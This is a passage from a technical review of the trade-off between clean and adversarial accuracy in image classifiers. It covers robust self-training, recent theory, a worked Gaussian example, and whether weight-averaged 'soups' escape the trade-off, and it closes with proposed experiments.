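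Building this classifier requires every possible image of each class. A real learner has only a sample, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. Separation in a dataset is also a weak requirement, because any finite set of distinct images is separated at some distance, even if the labels are random. Yang and colleagues recognise that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but they conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". The evidence supports that conclusion for the benchmark images, but it doesn't show that a learner can find the robust classifier from those images.

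Their training experiments show the same gap. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93.5% adversarial accuracy on its training images, but only 83.51% and 43.51% on test images. The network could therefore represent a function that was accurate and robust on its training images, but it had difficulty generalising to new ones.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and adversarial accuracy in several cases. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points but adversarial accuracy fell by 0.4. The adversarial accuracies were measured with a 10-step PGD attack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

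### Too little data to find the robust solution

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) assume that an accurate and robust solution exists and ask why training doesn't find it. They point out that people still recognise an image after an imperceptible change, so human vision is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. Human vision may therefore show only that robustness is compatible with human-level accuracy.

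Raghunathan and colleagues' main result is that extra training data can make a model worse on ordinary data, even when every label is correct. Their simplest example fits a linear function of three inputs to one training point, (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight but leaves the first two unconstrained. The learner uses the smallest weights that fit, so it sets those two to 0.

Suppose their true values are 1 and 0, and add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1. The smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5. If the inputs' variances are λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error is

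$$L=\lambda_1(w_1-1)^2+\lambda_2w_2^2$$

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, which are illustrative values, the extra example raises the error from 1 to 2.75. The first weight has improved, but the second has become wrong, and the second input varies much more. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, Raghunathan and colleagues show that this example increases the error whenever

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

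The example also shows that averaging can miss the true solution, (1, 0). Every average of (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) has two equal weights, so none can equal it, even with extrapolation. Giving the second solution a share of 2/11 lowers the error to 0.91, less than at either end. A larger share fits the extra example better but raises the error on ordinary data. The line therefore has a smooth trade-off and a peak in accuracy, even though a perfect solution exists off the line.

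The two labelled examples aren't enough to identify that perfect solution. Unlabelled data can help, because they show that the second input varies more than the first. Robust self-training first trains a standard model, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In this example, the linear version gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11, which fit the extra example exactly and reduce the error on ordinary data to 0.09.

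Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with no noise and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher error on ordinary data than the standard model that supplies the labels, and that its error under attack is equally low. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found that robust self-training removed most of the trade-off in learning a staircase-shaped function.

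They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. All the networks have the same architecture, and the attack is 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
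| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both measures by several points, so the earlier robust models were well below the limit for this architecture. It reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. Standard training also benefits from unlabelled images, and the robust model's clean accuracy was still 4.6 points below that of a standard model that used them, down from a gap of 7.9 points. A shortage of data therefore seems to explain part of the trade-off, but the experiment does not show whether it explains the rest.

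The effect of adding labelled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training sometimes helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but fell behind standard training when there were more.

Both trends could be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that in simple models with a weak attacker, the gap widens and then closes as the amount of data grows. With a strong attacker, the gap persists even with unlimited data.

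### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory still gives different answers under different assumptions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn to classify from labelled examples in their input. When the classes are Gaussian, the trade-off persists even with unlimited training tasks and examples per task. Gaussian classes overlap, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, so this result doesn't conflict with the existence proof for separated classes. To get equally close to the best possible accuracy, robust prediction also needs about √d examples for inputs with d features, while standard prediction needs only one.

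*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* studies adversarial training against weak attacks. "Geometric" in its title refers to the shape of the regions of input space that a classifier assigns to each class, not to a network's position in weight space. The paper builds on an earlier proof that adversarial training approaches a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy as the attack size ε shrinks to zero. If several classifiers reach that accuracy, it approaches one with the shortest boundary between classes. The paper adds guarantees for finite datasets under further assumptions. It is still unknown whether ε = 4/255 is small enough for this limit to be a good approximation on ImageNet.

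Some trade-offs in this literature don't involve an attacker. For example, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) analyses perturbations such as noise. If the perturbation changes more than half of a model's predictions, higher clean accuracy can mean lower accuracy after the perturbation. This is possible in a two-class problem because changing a wrong prediction makes it right. An attacker would leave wrong predictions unchanged, so the result doesn't apply to adversarial accuracy.

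*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) claims in its title to improve both measures. It also describes an argument by Stutz and colleagues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if one distinguishes perturbations that produce realistic images from those that don't. Improving both measures over ordinary adversarial training shows that the ordinary method did not achieve the best possible trade-off, but the improved model may still face one.

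In the most extensive recent experiment, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*) fine-tuned a standard vision transformer in seven ways and evaluated 231 models. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps with several of the methods. Adversarial accuracy at ε = 1/255 rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Both measures therefore improved at first, and the trade-off appeared only later.

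The frontier also depended on which weights the method trained. On Caltech256, training small modules around the attention layers gave a frontier with 57.5% more area under it than the average method's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training only the bias terms gave over 75% more area than average. All the methods started from the same network and used the same data, so at least some of the frontiers were well below the best achievable with that data. But the study used no adversarial training, so its frontiers are little evidence of the best compromise a robust model could reach.

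Li and colleagues also extend the theory of Tsipras and colleagues to argue that full fine-tuning lets a network use weaker and more fragile features. Their derivation contains an error. In their model, full fine-tuning doubles all the weights on the weak features, which leaves every prediction unchanged. They find that these features can now be weaker only because they count each feature twice, as if the two copies were independent. The experimental results don't depend on this derivation.

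### A constructed example with a fundamental trade-off

This constructed example has a fundamental trade-off and still reproduces the main findings about soups. Each input has two independent Gaussian features. The first has means of 1 and −1 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.3 and −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.4.

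A linear classifier with weights (1, t) computes x₁ + t x₂ and chooses the class by the sign of the result. With Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, its accuracies are

$$A(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+0.3t}{\sqrt{1+0.04t^2}}\right),\qquad R(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+0.3t-0.4(1+|t|)}{\sqrt{1+0.04t^2}}\right)$$

The standard model, at t = 7.5, has a clean accuracy of 96.4%, the highest any classifier can achieve on these data. The robust model, at t = 0, ignores the second feature and has an adversarial accuracy of 72.6%, also the highest possible. The attacker can always shift the second feature by 0.3, which removes all its information, and the first by 0.4, which leaves the class means at 0.6 and −0.6. Even the best classifier then gets only Φ(0.6) = 72.6% of examples right.

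Averaging the weights (1, 7.5) and (1, 0) with mixing weight β gives t = 7.5β. The last three columns of the table show accuracy without an attack after a shift changes the mean of the second feature from 0.3 to 0.1, 0 or −0.1, with the opposite sign in the other class:

| t | β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Mean 0.1 | Mean 0 | Mean −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −1/3 | 58.8% | 15.2% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 86.8% |
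| 0 (robust) | 0 | 84.1% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2.5 | 1/3 | 94.1% | 62.3% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 3.75 | 1/2 | 95.5% | 57.1% | 86.4% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| 7.5 (standard) | 1 | 96.4% | 46.7% | 83.4% | 71.0% | 55.5% |

As t increases from 0 to 7.5, clean accuracy rises and adversarial accuracy falls throughout. Values of t outside this range are worse on both measures, so interpolation covers the entire frontier of these linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier might improve on the intermediate trade-offs, but no classifier, linear or not, could reach both the maximum clean accuracy and the maximum adversarial accuracy, because only the standard model has 96.4% clean accuracy.

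The trade-off depends strongly on the attack. With ε = 0.1 instead of 0.4, the most robust classifier has t = 5.6, with 96.3% clean accuracy and 91.1% adversarial accuracy, compared with 96.4% and 90.8% for the standard model. The trade-off still exists but is too small to matter in practice.

### Four findings that seem to support the geometric explanation

Supporters of the geometric explanation could build an argument from four findings about soups:

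1. Accuracy changes smoothly between a standard and a robust model that share a starting point.
2. Accuracy on some natural shifts peaks between the two models.
3. Extrapolating past one of the models can improve accuracy.
4. Changing 768 of 86 million weights switches a network from its standard to its robust mode.

These four properties don't establish that the two models are close together in weight space and rely on compatible features, and that nearby weights should therefore combine their strengths. The constructed example has all four properties, but this conclusion is false there.

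A smooth path shows that the networks along it work, but not that any of them avoids the trade-off. In the token soups, as in the example, each step towards the standard model raises clean accuracy and lowers adversarial accuracy. Soups that beat a random choice between the two models don't show whether the trade-off is geometric or fundamental either. In the example, the equal average has 57.1% adversarial accuracy, compared with 48.6% for a random choice with the same clean accuracy.

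A barrier would be equally uninformative, because separately trained standard networks usually have one between them even though they share an objective.

Accuracy can peak under natural shift even if interpolation doesn't escape the trade-off. In the example, a shift that reduces the mean of the second feature to 0.1 makes that feature less informative, but it still helps classification. Accuracy is therefore highest at t = 2.5, where the classifier gives the feature less weight than the standard model does. If the shift removes all of the feature's information, the robust model is best. A peak shows only that a certain mixture of features works best under that particular shift.

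Natural shifts also test something different from adversarial attacks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that robustness guarantees may rely on a threat model that natural shifts don't satisfy. In the fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues, accuracy on images from new domains closely followed ordinary accuracy and showed no trade-off with it. A network could therefore do well on both photographs and drawings and still face a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy.

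Some peaks may come from averaging itself, since ordinary soups improve accuracy even when every ingredient is a standard model. Croce and colleagues found soups that were more robust than either ingredient, but these mixed two robust models, so they concern a conflict between kinds of attack rather than between clean and adversarial accuracy.

Extrapolation can help for the same reason that accuracy can peak between the two models. If a shift reverses the sign of the second feature's mean, the best classifier in the example has t = −2.5, which gives the standard model a share of −1/3. This classifier is 2.7 points better than the robust model under that shift, but far worse on ordinary data and under attack. The best soups of Croce and colleagues also gave the standard model a negative share on Conflict Stimuli, where texture points to the wrong class. Extrapolation that improved clean and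 adversarial accuracy together would be better evidence for the geometric explanation, but neither soup study found this.

Switching modes changes only 768 weights, so one set of shared weights can support both modes. Rebuffi and colleagues found further support for this when they adapted ImageNet networks to five other datasets, training either the final classifier alone or the classifier and the classification token. Training the token as well raised mean accuracy from 72.65% to 80.17% for a co-trained network that started in its robust mode, but only from 73.44% to 75.16% for a network with only adversarial training. The shared weights of the co-trained network evidently contain useful features that the robust mode does not use.

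The small number of switching weights suggests that the network has enough capacity to store both sets of features, but it doesn't show that one classifier can use both at once. In the example, changing one number, t, switches between two separate functions, the standard model and the robust one. Similarly, the co-trained network has both strengths only if its user knows which images an attacker has changed.

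### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The clearest evidence against a fundamental trade-off would be a single ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet, that reaches 82.64% clean accuracy and at least 54.15% adversarial accuracy. The second figure is the robust model's result under the stronger combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The data and architecture should stay the same because a larger network or extra images could improve both measures for other reasons.

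Researchers could test the geometric explanation directly by looking beyond the line of soups. They could take a soup that balances clean and adversarial accuracy well, continue training all its weights on clean and attacked images, and measure whether both accuracies rise. They should also give the same additional training to a network that was not averaged, to show whether the soup was a useful starting point. If runs from many starting points all stopped at the same frontier, that would suggest a fundamental limit but not prove one, because every run might share the same weakness in training.

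Varying the amount of training data would help distinguish a limit that holds for every classifier from one that comes from a finite sample. Both the standard and the robust model should receive the added data, as in the comparison with standard self-training on CIFAR-10. If the gap in clean accuracy approached zero, a shortage of data would be the better explanation. If the gap levelled off above zero in increasingly large networks, the case for a lasting conflict would be stronger. Repeating the measurements at several values of ε would show whether the conflict disappears for weak attacks, as the theory for small ε predicts.

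Soup experiments also need controls for the general benefit of averaging. Researchers could fine-tune two standard and two robust copies of the same starting model for the same amount of training, average each pair separately, and compare the gains with those from averaging a standard copy with a robust one. Only a gain beyond these controls would need to be explained by the two objectives.

Artificial data could provide a final check, because researchers can calculate the best possible accuracies on such data exactly. They could train neural networks on data like those in the constructed example, average the networks' weights and compare the resulting soups with the known limit. If the soups fell short of that limit while other training methods came closer, the gap would reflect the choice of weights rather than the data.
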